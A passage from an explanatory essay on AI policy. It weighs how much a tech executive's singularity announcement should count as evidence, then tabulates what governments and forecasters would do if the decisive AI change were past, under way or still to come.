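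A motive for making a statement weakens it as evidence. Suppose a chief executive would be 90 per cent likely to announce a singularity if one had begun, and 60 per cent likely if it had not, because the announcement attracts investors. Someone who thought a singularity 20 per cent likely should then raise that estimate to only about 27 per cent on hearing the announcement. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", told his interviewers in December that he found the need for limits hard to accept, and that his confidence in full recursive self-improvement going well for people was "not super-high", according to Sanders. Even this statement is partly in his interest, since shared limits could also hold back OpenAI's rivals.

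### What to do under each answer

A government and a forecaster would act differently depending on whether the decisive change is past, under way or still to come.

| | Past | Under way | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's main task | Repair lasting harm, such as climate change | Slow or steer AI research while people still can | Create the laws and expertise it will need |
| Limits on AI | Ordinary product safety rules | In force now | Drafted now, with a clear trigger |
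| Forecaster's starting point | Steady growth of recent decades | The latest months of AI progress | Steady growth, with some chance of a jump |
| Evidence to watch | Whether old trends continue | Whether each gain in AI speeds up the next | The share of AI research that AI does |

Several actions make sense in all three columns. Governments should give independent inspectors access to AI companies' internal data, because outsiders can't otherwise tell the second column from the third. Governments should also keep enough trained staff to take back any public service they hand to AI. They should support people who lose their income early on, since British workers' wages in 1780 took sixty years to catch up, which was too long for those workers to wait. Forecasters should write down dated predictions, so that people can check, without relying on hindsight, whether the future has become harder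 to foresee.

The hardest decision is whether to limit the most capable systems before anyone knows which column is right. If the decisive change has already happened, a limit delays new medicines and other useful things. If it is under way, waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Kemp's warning about emergency powers also applies, because governments don't always give them up. A limit that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce both dangers if they review the evidence each time.
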